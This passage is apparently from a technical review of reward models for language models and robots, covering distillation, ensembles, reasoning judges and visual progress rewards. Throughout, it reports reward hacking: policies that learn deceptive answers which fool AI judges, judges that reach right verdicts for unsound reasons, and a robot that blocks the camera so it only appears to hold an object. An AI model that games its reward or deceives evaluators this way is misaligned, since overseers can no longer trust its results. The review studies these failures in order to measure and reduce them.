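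If the teacher scores two answers 8 and 5, the loss is lowest when the small model scores them exactly three points apart. The Bradley–Terry loss instead keeps falling as the gap widens, even when one answer is only slightly better. The method also uses the text loss described above.

Zhou and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 10,000 instructions. The first two rows of the table use answers that other models wrote and GPT-4o judged. The last two use pairs from a curated public dataset whose labels GPT-4o agreed with. In normal pairs, both answers have the same style.

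| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, new pairs | 91.9 | 62.3 | 13.6 |
| RM-Distiller, new pairs | 86.4 | 64.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o judging directly | 83.8 | 70.9 | 48.2 |
| Bradley–Terry, curated pairs | 81.7 | 64.5 | 43.2 |
| RM-Distiller, curated pairs | 87.0 | 68.9 | 42.0 |

Training with RM-Distiller on the new pairs more than doubled accuracy on hard cases, where the incorrect response has the more appealing style. The model was still wrong on about two thirds of them, so style continued to outweigh correctness. GPT-4o, the teacher, scored just under 50% on these cases, and a student model cannot easily learn to avoid a bias that its teacher has. Ordinary training on the curated pairs gave higher accuracy on hard cases than RM-Distiller had on the new pairs, and using RM-Distiller on the curated pairs brought no further gain. The choice of pairs seems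 to have mattered more than the training method.

In reinforcement learning, RM-Distiller beat the Bradley–Terry model in all six combinations of algorithm and prompt set, by 1.9 to 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4o was both the reward model's teacher and the judge of the results, so some of that gain may reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

The method also adapts quickly to a new domain. After training on 10,000 Arabic instructions, the small model ranked 85.4% of Arabic test pairs correctly, compared with 83.2% for the best general reward models. But the test pairs came from the same dataset as the instructions, so the result doesn't show that the model would work in a domain it has never seen.

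### Searching for the model's own errors

All these methods depend on someone guessing which errors a reward model will make. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model itself to find these errors. Its method, REFORM, looks for good answers that the model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high.

To find a good answer with a low score, it starts with a policy trained to give good answers. At each step, REFORM considers the policy's five most likely next tokens and picks the one that maximises

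−r(text so far) + α ln π(token)

The first term steers generation towards text that the reward model scores low, and the second keeps the text readable. The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, which would favour unlikely tokens. REFORM searches for bad answers with high scores by starting from a policy trained on reversed labels and steering it towards high reward.

REFORM began one search with a request for help with a cyberattack on a bank. Both answers in the original data explained how to do it, and the reward model scored them 3.28 and 2.08. REFORM found a refusal with erratic spelling and capitalization that the reward model scored −1.21.

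Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fitted best, since earlier work suggested that such pairs have the most influence. They added the errors to the training data, which grew by 10%, and retrained the reward model from scratch. They then altered test answers by padding them or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the retrained model's accuracy less than that of ordinary reward models or RRM, which used about eight times the original amount of data. Resistance to capitalisation, however, got slightly worse.

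Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Both drops are within the noise for 512 test examples. The reward model had to be retrained from scratch, because fine-tuning the existing one on the new examples alone reduced accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, close to guessing. Penalising changes to the model's internal representation during fine-tuning recovered less than one percentage point.

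The search was best at finding good answers that scored too low. It was no better than simpler methods at finding bad answers that scored too high, which are the errors a policy exploits. Considering ten tokens at each step instead of five found more of them but made the text less readable. The method also assumes that a policy trained to write good answers writes only good answers. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest asking people to label the discovered examples, which would test that assumption but add labelling costs.

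### Lowering the score of unfamiliar outputs

A reward model that cannot score an unfamiliar answer correctly could at least score it cautiously. The usual way to do this is to train several reward models that differ in their random starting points or data, and to treat disagreement between them as a warning. The policy then trains on their lowest score, or on

mean score − k × variance

Suppose five reward models all give a familiar answer about 3 points, and give a strange one 5, 1, 4.5, 2 and 5. The strange answer has the higher mean, 3.5, but its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 2.8. Subtracting k times the variance, with k = 1, lowers its score to 0.7, well below the familiar answer's score of about 3.

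Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with a larger reward model as the reference reward. When they picked the best of many sampled answers, the cautious scores practically eliminated over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty removed it.

Ensembles fail when their members share an error. If all five models add 0.02 points per word, an answer that is 100 words longer gains two points from each of them. The variance between their scores doesn't change, so it doesn't reveal the error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found this problem in practice in *Helping or Herding?* Ensembles whose members came from separately pre-trained language models generalised better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning. But even these did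 not stop reward hacking, because all the members had learned similar errors from the same preference data. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring, and using it to score unfamiliar answers cautiously penalises good ones as much as bad ones.

### One reward model for many tasks

If narrow training data causes these failures, a natural response is to pre-train a single reward model on very diverse data and then adapt it with a few labels. Researchers have tried two main sources of such data.

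For WorldPM, Wang, Lin and colleagues built 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by treating the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs. The learned preferences transferred surprisingly well. In a smaller trial, a model trained only on the mathematics site scored 83.3% on RewardBench, compared with 84.4% for one trained on StackExchange generally.

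The benefit of scale depended on what the test measured. On answers with planted errors or irrelevant content, performance improved steadily with more data at every model size. On questions with a known correct answer, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on every test, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none. On human or AI preferences between chat answers, more data did not help at any size. Wang, Lin and colleagues think this is partly because the models came to rely less on length and formatting, and so agreed less with judges who still rewarded both. Adjusting for style put the largest model ahead of the middle one on most of these preference tests, but more data still did not bring steady improvement.

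Pre-training helps most when labels are scarce. It raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 69.9% to 77.2% when the model had 7,000 labelled pairs for its final training. With 800,000 pairs, the gain was smaller, from 79.4% to 83.0%, and pre-training slightly lowered accuracy on several other tests.

The second source of data needs no votes or labels. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, collected answers from many language models. Their reward model, POLAR, learns to give a higher score to two answers from the same model (A₁ and A₂) than to answers from different models (A₁ and B):

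L = −ln σ( r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B) )

Here σ is the logistic function. POLAR then learns from a smaller set of human rankings which differences people care about. To score an answer, it needs a good reference answer to compare with.

Dou and colleagues trained five POLAR models of up to a billion parameters and found that the pre-training loss was close to 0.9 × N^−0.0425, where N is the number of parameters. By this formula, a model ten times larger has about 9% less loss. The formula fits very well, but the loss measures how well POLAR recognises which model wrote an answer, not how well it trains a policy.

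They measured that separately, by training policies and testing them on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the averages for one policy, InternLM3-8B.

| Reward model used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| 7B, no pre-training, no reference answers | 59.7 |
| WorldPM 72B, no reference answers | 60.5 |
| 7B, no pre-training, with reference answers | 60.8 |
| POLAR 7B, with reference answers | 63.2 |

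POLAR's pre-training added 2.4 points, and the reference answers added about one point. Given reference answers, a model a tenth the size of WorldPM matched WorldPM without any special pre-training, so POLAR's lead over WorldPM does not show that POLAR's pre-training is better. POLAR is also limited as a general reward model because someone has to supply a good reference answer for every training prompt.

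Tests on fixed pairs predict these gains poorly. POLAR's 1.8 and 7 billion parameter versions predicted human preferences about equally well, but a Llama policy averaged 52.7 after training with the smaller one and 56.3 with the larger. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and Brantley (2026) found a similar gap with images. Two versions of their label-free reward model tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at spotting hallucinations. Retraining on the policy's own outputs, labelled by an automatic verifier, reduced hallucinations in captions but lowered the score on every reward benchmark.

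In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter judge of short stories. They used each smaller judge to train policies, then had the 32-billion judge rate the policies' stories. When the policy had four billion parameters, training it with a 14-billion judge that gave its verdict directly led to stories rated 231 points higher than training it with a four-billion judge. On the standard Elo scale, this means winning about 79% of comparisons. It can therefore be worth making a reward model larger than the policy it trains.

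Higher accuracy again did not mean a better policy. In one series of checkpoints from the same judge, the version that matched the 32-billion-parameter judge on 79.2% of pairs trained a better policy than a later version that matched it on 82.3%. The larger judge's ratings may be unreliable here, because it was trained on Reddit votes on stories written by people, not by these policies. In one of the highly rated runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

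### Telling generalisation from wider coverage

A reward model may do better on unfamiliar data because it relies on better features, or only because its new training data resembles the test. Wider coverage is useful, but a policy in training will keep producing outputs that the data does not cover. Public benchmarks make it difficult to tell which explanation is right. *RMGAP* (2026), for example, tests generalisation across diverse preferences with text from public language models and existing datasets, which are also common sources of training data.

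A better experiment would withhold a whole domain and a whole shortcut, such as tenancy law and overconfident wording, from everything the reward model learns from. Researchers would then train three versions. The baseline would get ordinary extra pairs, as many as the remedy adds. Another version would get the remedy, and a third would train directly on the withheld material to show what full coverage could achieve. The measure would be

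share of gap closed = (remedy − baseline) / (full coverage − baseline)

If the baseline ranked 60% of the withheld pairs correctly, the version with the remedy 70%, and the version trained on the withheld domain 80%, the remedy would have closed half the gap without training data from that domain. Sorting the test pairs by their similarity to the nearest training example would provide a further check, since a gain that comes from coverage should shrink as similarity falls. Pre-trained models such as WorldPM, which was trained on 15 million pairs, may already have seen examples from the withheld domain. For these models, the domain could be an invented set of rules supplied in the prompt.

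The researchers would also need to train policies against all three versions, because only training a policy searches for answers that the reward model overrates. Following the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues, they would use at least two unrelated starting policies and track length, stated confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. The remedy would pass if experts rated answers from its policies above those from the baseline, and its policies did not drift towards the withheld shortcut or any of the other tracked features. If the remedy's reward model ranked the withheld pairs well but the policies trained against it still became overconfident, the remedy would have improved the test score without making the reward safe to optimise.

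## Reward models that reason before they score

If a reward model returns only a number, a developer can't tell why one answer scored higher. The model may have caught an error in the other answer or simply favoured the longer one. A generative reward model reads the prompt and usually two answers, writes a comparison in ordinary text, and then picks the better one.

Developers usually train a reasoning reward model by reinforcement learning, often with GRPO, on labelled preference pairs. The model writes several analyses of the same pair, and each gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the right verdict and 0 otherwise. If both reach the right verdict, an analysis that finds a real error therefore gets the same reward as one that praises the preferred response's layout.

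### What reasoning adds and what it costs

Writing an analysis lets the judge use more computation to evaluate the answers. It can redo a calculation or check a word count against a limit, whereas a scalar reward model has to produce its score in a single pass.

The advantage of reasoning before scoring seems to depend on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models on seven sets of preference pairs. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model averaged 68.7%, while the paper's own 7-billion-parameter generative model averaged 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, which does not match the scores it lists.) With 32 billion parameters, the generative model reached 73.0%, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter scalar model at 71.8%. The models also differed in their training data.

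The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites one comparison in which a generative model wrote about 900 tokens per judgement and a model that uses less compute wrote one token. In policy training, the judge has to score every answer, so at 900 tokens per judgement, eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts would require about 7.2 million tokens. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues needed as many GPU nodes to run the judge as to train the policy.

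The survey suggests first running a model that needs little compute, then using the generative one only for uncertain cases. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single model fills both roles and reasons only when its confidence in an immediate verdict is low, which cut token use by 22.5%.

*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge's written analysis with a short sequence of internal vectors. The sequences were about a ninth as long as the text from a comparable judge, and judging was six to seven times faster. The latent judge averaged 69.0% accuracy on eight benchmarks, compared with 68.1% for the judge that wrote text. A judge may not need readable reasons to be accurate, but a person who wants to check its reasons would have to rely on a second model's reconstruction of them.

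### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges with almost equal benchmark scores: RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model, and Qwen3-14B, a general language model. They used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The judge compared each of the policy's answers with one from another model, and the policy earned +1 for a win and −1 otherwise.

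The reward rose steadily in both runs. On tests of science, mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on average, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to spurious correctness:

spurious correctness = right verdicts with an unsound rationale / all right verdicts

In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained against this judge could earn reward by adding bullet points to an unsympathetic reply.

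To measure spurious correctness, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a reference rationale for each pair of answers. Gemini listed the decisive differences between them and checked whether the judge had identified those differences. The table gives the results as percentages. HelpSteer3 is a set of pairs with written comments from human reviewers, and PPE-Preference is another preference benchmark.

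| Benchmark | Right verdicts, Qwen3-14B | Right verdicts, RRM-32B | Spurious share, Qwen3-14B | Spurious share, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B reached the right verdict through sound reasoning on 44.5% of all pairs, compared with 30.6% for RRM-32B. The two judges also differ in size and training, so this comparison alone cannot show that unsound reasoning caused the collapse.

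### Rewarding sound reasons

R-Align changes the judge's reward so that it is 1 only when the verdict is right and the rationale matches the reference. Gemini was too expensive to call throughout training, so GPT-OSS-120B checked whether the rationales matched. Lai and colleagues compared R-Align with training on verdicts alone, then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B, which had averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks before this training.

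| Judge | Right verdicts, HelpSteer3 | Spurious share, HelpSteer3 | Trained policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

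Training the 14B judge on verdicts alone made it slightly more accurate but raised its spurious share from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align, which also rewards sound rationales, lowered the share to 29.2%. Policies trained with the R-Align judges scored just over two points higher on average than those trained with the verdict-only judges.

The policy trained with the 14B R-Align judge improved only on three tests of general chat ability. On Arena-Hard, for example, its score rose from 26.5 to 60.2. Its scores on the other five tests, which covered mathematics, science, code and following precise instructions, fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

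Lai and colleagues also report that the share of pairs a judge gets right for sound reasons predicts policy performance far better than its accuracy does, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.37 on HelpSteer3. Much of this contrast seems to come from the collapsed RRM-32B run, because the correlations among the six judges in the table are 0.90 and 0.81. The 14B verdict-only judge trained a slightly better policy than its starting model did, despite having a higher spurious share.

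### Whether the reference reasons can be trusted

Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference rationales and checked the judges against them. For HelpSteer3, it merged the human reviewers' comments into one explanation. The other two benchmarks supply only labels, so Gemini was given the right verdict and wrote a justification for it. A judge with a high spurious share might therefore just reason differently from Gemini. Gemini's own spurious share on PPE-Preference was 1.6%, the lowest of any model tested, even though its verdicts there were less accurate than Qwen3-14B's.

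Lai and colleagues tested the checking step, in which Gemini decides whether a model's rationale agrees with the reference, on 53 HelpSteer3 pairs where Qwen3-14B had given the right verdict. Gemini's decisions matched those of human annotators with an F1 score of 0.904, where 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence that Gemini can compare two explanations, but it doesn't show that the references give the real reasons. The test also covered only HelpSteer3, the benchmark whose references drew on human comments.

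There may also be more than one valid reason to prefer one response in a pair. Lai and colleagues reply that strong models rarely depart from the reference reasons. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5's spurious share was between 3.4% and 11.7%, which supports their view, although AI models may also tend to explain their choices in similar ways.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence by measuring judges against reasons people had written. GPT-5 split the HelpSteer3 comments into separate points, and another model counted how many of these points a judge had found. Using a different model to count barely changed the scores.

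One prompt asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. Both o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer. o3 pointed out that the losing answer exceeded the limit and left out the game's name, while o3-mini praised the winning answer for its emoji and for a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters.

The best of 19 models found only about 40% of the points that human annotators made. Training one judge on verdicts alone lowered its share from 25% to 21%, while rewarding both verdict and reasons raised it to 37%. Verdict-only training also increased the proportion of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%, while the combined reward almost eliminated such reasons. On creative writing, with different annotators, the combined reward added only about one percentage point to the share found.

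Policy training with the combined-reward judge raised the creative-writing score on Arena-Hard to 69%, compared with 62% for the verdict-only judge. But Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, and Liu, Yu and colleagues found that a policy can learn to deceive it. They trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which they also used as the reference. Judges that reasoned agreed with the reference about as well as judges that didn't. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges soon began reward hacking, while those trained with the reasoning judges earned high scores from the reference.

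The reasoning judges needed access to the reference's reasoning to achieve this. But the policies earned their high scores by writing deceptive answers that also fooled other AI judges. One policy, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard this way. A judge trained to reason like a stronger model may therefore miss the same flaws that model misses.

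### Whether the rationale caused the verdict

R-Align compares one text with another, so a judge could pass by learning to write the expected reasons while still choosing the winner by length. As Pan and colleagues point out, a reward model given only text cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification written to fit a decision. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the rationale, their judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

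One way to test for this is to change something that should not matter. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave AI judges pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from an older extraction program. They kept the texts fixed but hid the source labels, swapped them or added meaningless badges. The judges' explanations often shifted to fit the labels. The effect was smaller when a judge had to record its evidence before scoring and could not change it afterwards.

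Researchers can also interrupt the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning after each token and made the model answer immediately. They compared the probability of its eventual answer at each cut with the probability after the full reasoning. If the probability is already 95% after the first few words and stays there, the rest of the reasoning has almost no effect on the answer.

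Researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only correct answers. The measured effect of the reasoning on the model's answers fell on 19 tasks and ended near zero on 18. Adding this measure to the reward increased the effect without lowering accuracy. None of the tasks involved judging answers, so the result shows only that rewarding outcomes can leave reasoning with little influence.

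Yuan and colleagues tested whether a judge's internal reasoning vectors affect its verdict. For 398 pairs of answers, they rewrote one criterion in the rubric to favour a chosen answer and had the judge reason under the new version. They then restored the original rubric but kept the vectors from the new reasoning. The judge's preference still moved towards the chosen answer, so the vectors did affect the verdict. A similar test could show whether the written reasons in an R-Align judge affect its verdict.

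### Merging specialist judges

A general-purpose judge has to check proofs, trace through code and recognise harmful requests. Training it for one of these jobs can make it worse at another. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that training a judge on mathematics raised its mathematics score on RewardBench from 86.6% to 96.4% but lowered its safety score from 71.9% to 68.9%.

Their method, RM-OPD, first trains separate judges for mathematics, code and safety. A new student judge then writes its own analyses, and the specialist for that subject scores every token:

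signal = ln(specialist's probability) − ln(student's probability)

Suppose the student gives the next word a 10% chance and the specialist gives it 40%. The signal is ln(0.40/0.10), or about 1.39, so training makes that word more likely. The student receives this kind of signal throughout the analysis instead of a single score at the end. The specialist also receives written criteria for its subject that the student does not.

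Mathematics analyses are long and made up 63% of the tokens, so RM-OPD weights the subjects equally. Without this step, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety.

Across 16 test sets, a student based on a DeepSeek model averaged 76.1%, compared with 72.7% for ordinary training on the mixed data and 75.1% for using the matching specialist on each test. A student based on a Qwen model reached 75.4%, compared with 71.5% for mixed training and 77.4% for the specialists.

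The results were less consistent outside the three subjects. On pairs of creative-writing answers, RM-OPD scored 65.0% and mixed training 67.7%. When the judge had to pick the best of several creative answers, RM-OPD led by 5.3 points.

Su and colleagues warn that the student copies its specialists' confident mistakes. The specialists were trained on verdicts alone, and this kind of training made Lai and colleagues' 14B judge less sound. RM-OPD could therefore pass on unsound reasons as readily as sound ones. Su and colleagues measured accuracy but not spurious correctness, and they did not train a policy with the merged judge.

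### Supervising reasons without a reference

Most preference data record which answer people chose but not why. An AI model can assess a judge's reasons without a human critique for reference, but Wang, Wang and colleagues found this unreliable. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly decided whether the critique was sound 73% of the time, and 92% of the time when it could compare the critique's main points with those of a human critique. The cheaper GPT-5-mini improved from 49% to 86%.

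They therefore trained a separate model, MetaRM, to predict how well a judge's critique would match a human's, then used it on pairs that had labels but no human critiques. Its predictions got worse as the judge changed during training, unless they kept updating it with new critiques of the pairs that people had critiqued. With updates, using MetaRM worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair, but only on data similar to its training set. Rewarding critiques in this way raised the 7B judge's average across the seven sets of preference pairs from 61.6% to 63.4%.

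Adding errors to correct answers could provide reasons for preferring one answer over another without requiring humans to explain them. If a program breaks correct code by changing one line, the location of the error is known, and a judge model can be rewarded for finding it. This would work less well for tact or originality, where the reason for a preference may not be a single fault.

A convincing test would withhold all human explanations for one subject from training. Experts would then write their own reasons for a sample of pairs without seeing the judge's. The result would be progress if the judge's spurious share were close to that of a judge trained on expert reasons for that subject, and if removing the fault it cited changed its verdict. People would also need to prefer answers from a policy trained against this judge to answers from one trained against a verdict-only judge, even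 late in training, when both policies have had time to exploit their judges.

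## Reward models for robots

In a simulator, a reward program, including one written by a language model, can read exactly how far a drawer is open. A real robot usually has only camera images, so the system has to infer from them whether the drawer is closed.

Earlier systems used a separate check for each task. *QT-Opt* (2018) trained robot arms to grasp objects from a bin. After each attempt, it moved the arm out of view and took a picture, then dropped whatever the gripper held and took another. If enough pixels differed, it counted the grasp as a success. The check sometimes missed small objects. Three of 28 apparent failures by a policy with a 96% success rate were successful grasps. A developer would need a different check for closing a drawer or folding a towel.

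Even a perfect success check gives a weak policy little to learn from. If the policy succeeds in 5% of attempts, the other 95% all score zero, whether the gripper nearly reached the object or went the wrong way. The problem is worse for long tasks, because a policy that completes each of five stages half the time finishes only about 3% of its attempts.

### From video to a score

A vision-language model can replace these separate checks. It converts frames from a video into vectors and processes them with the instruction, such as "pull the drawer out". Developers fine-tune it on scored videos to output a grade or a probability of success.

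A success reward depends on whether the robot has completed the task, while a progress reward depends on how far it has got. A reward model can estimate progress once, at the end of an attempt, or at every frame. Some models combine several functions. For example, the reward model Robometer learns from both progress labels on frames and preferences between whole attempts, according to *Dream2Reward* (2026).

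The easiest way to label progress is by elapsed time, so frame 30 of a 100-frame demonstration gets 0.3. But a reward model can fit these labels on successful demonstrations by raising its score over time, without learning to recognize progress. Some developers therefore add reversed videos with falling labels, though real failures can look different. For example, a robot dropping a cup doesn't look like a reversed video of a robot picking one up.

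*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, with labels that decrease when the robot loses progress. None of the evaluators tracked these decreases reliably. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given a video's frames in order, 74% of the decreases it reported were real, but it detected only 24% of all real decreases. Scores for whole attempts were more useful. Among the 10% of attempts that Robometer scored highest, the share that completed the task was about twice what it would be in a random 10%.

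### Accuracy and the trained policy

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training set of 45,072 scored examples and a test set of 2,831. A person checked every score in the test set. Scores run from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement.

Most of the source videos show successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from them. They cut some videos short and paired others with a new instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, counts as a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, and as a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. Without these examples, the average error of their 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.85 points to 1.45.

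Lee and colleagues also compared three types of learned reward on three simulated tasks: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, and progress in five grades. Policies trained on either progress reward did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while policies trained on the learned success-or-failure reward did significantly worse. They chose five grades because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale.

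They then trained policies against versions of the graded reward model from different stages of its training. The more accurate the version was on held-out attempts, the better the policy performed, with a correlation of 0.83. This supports measuring accuracy before training a policy, but the test compared only versions of one model, which may differ more in how many errors they make than in which kinds.

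On a real robot arm, the researchers trained policies for two tasks and ran 20 trials of each:

| Reward used in training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward's gains over the starting policy are too large to be due to chance. On the toy task it falls 25 points short of human judgement, but that gap has a standard error of about 15 points, so the true difference could be small. Gemini, a model built for robotics, made some glaring mistakes. For example, it gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and when asked to describe the video, it wrote that the gripper had grasped the handle and pulled.

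### Errors that optimisation amplifies

A low average error can hide the errors that matter most in training. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a set whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer opened at least 54 millimetres. If it did not, and the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimetres further, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure. The simulator measured how far each drawer opened, but the reward models received only images.

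| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's true completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Robometer, re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% |

Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 points but also raised the rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in failures.

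Robometer's accuracy gave no warning either. Given a random success and a random failure by the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-object failure, this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. Wrong-object failures made up only about 17% of all failures, so they had little effect on the average:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

The 0.91 is for the other failures, most of which made little progress and were easy to recognise.

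The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights each outcome by e^(r/β), explains why training made wrong-object failures more common. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures, which implies an average of about 0.18 for other failures. If every attempt received the average score for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Opening the wrong drawer can become more common even if it scores lower than opening the right one, as long as it scores higher than the policy's usual attempt.

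Luo and colleagues turn this into a rule: under light optimisation, a type of failure becomes more common if its average score exceeds that of the attempts it competes with. They tested the rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the red cube. In one arrangement, Robometer gave decoy stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. The researchers predicted that decoy stacks would increase, and training raised them from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, they predicted no increase, and decoy stacks disappeared.

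The rule was right in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. Applying it takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts by the starting policy, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run. But someone has to know which kind of failure to label, so the check would miss any that nobody had thought of. It would also miss any that the starting policy never produces.

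Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction did not name back in its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. Opening the upper drawer then earned little reward. The method requires a simulator during training, but the resulting policies worked on a real arm. In 120 trials per reward, policies trained on the re-rendered images opened the wrong drawer 10.8% of the time, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training and 8.3% for the starting policy.

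RoboReward-8B failed in the same way even though its training data included altered instructions. Those examples teach a model to distinguish between tasks, but apparently not between drawers. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

### New objects, tasks and scenes

How well a robot reward model generalises depends on what is new in the test. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to rank camera images in the same order as the hand-written rewards of about two dozen simulated tasks. Rewording the instructions lowered its ranking accuracy by only 0.002. On a new task, closing a drawer, its accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, close to guessing, even though it had trained on opening a drawer and on closing doors and windows.

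Krack and colleagues attribute the drop to the true reward for closing a drawer, which is almost always zero when the robot moves at random. On expert demonstrations, the rank correlation fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72. They also tried the network on a real robot, where the task and instruction were familiar and only the images were new. They had no true reward to compare with, so they could only inspect the predictions by eye. They trained policies on tasks the network had already seen and kept the simulator's success signal as the main reward.

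*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the intention behind a person's demonstration, so that a robot can reuse an existing reward with new objects. For example, after a person demonstrates packing a paintbrush, the model infers the intention "pack art supplies" and treats modelling clay as equivalent to the paintbrush. In tests with new objects and layouts but the same four tabletop tasks, the method identified the movement a person would prefer more often than the best alternative did, by 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on the two harder ones. The system received descriptions of the objects in words, so these results do not show whether it could recognise modelling clay on camera. A small test on a real robot arm compared candidate movements but did not train a policy.

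Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, tested policies in simulated houses that had not appeared in training. They also used two kinds of instruction that were new to the starting policy, which asked it to find an object by comparison ("the largest apple") or by use ("something I can sit on"). The policy then trained on each kind for 50 million steps, with a reward that included the simulator's true success signal. The experiment therefore shows that the same reward design can help a policy learn new tasks, but it does not show that a visual reward can judge those tasks on its own.

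The vision-language model was used only for the first 200,000 steps, when it estimated progress through a list of subgoals to initialise the network that predicts future reward. After that, the reward was the success signal plus a small bonus for choosing actions confidently. On the "something I can sit on" tasks, the full method succeeded 90.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the success signal alone. The success signal with the confidence bonus reached 89.7%, so the visual progress estimates added little to the success rate beyond the bonus. On the comparison tasks, the full method gained 1.1 points.

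### A gripper that hides the object

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched a robot through one camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

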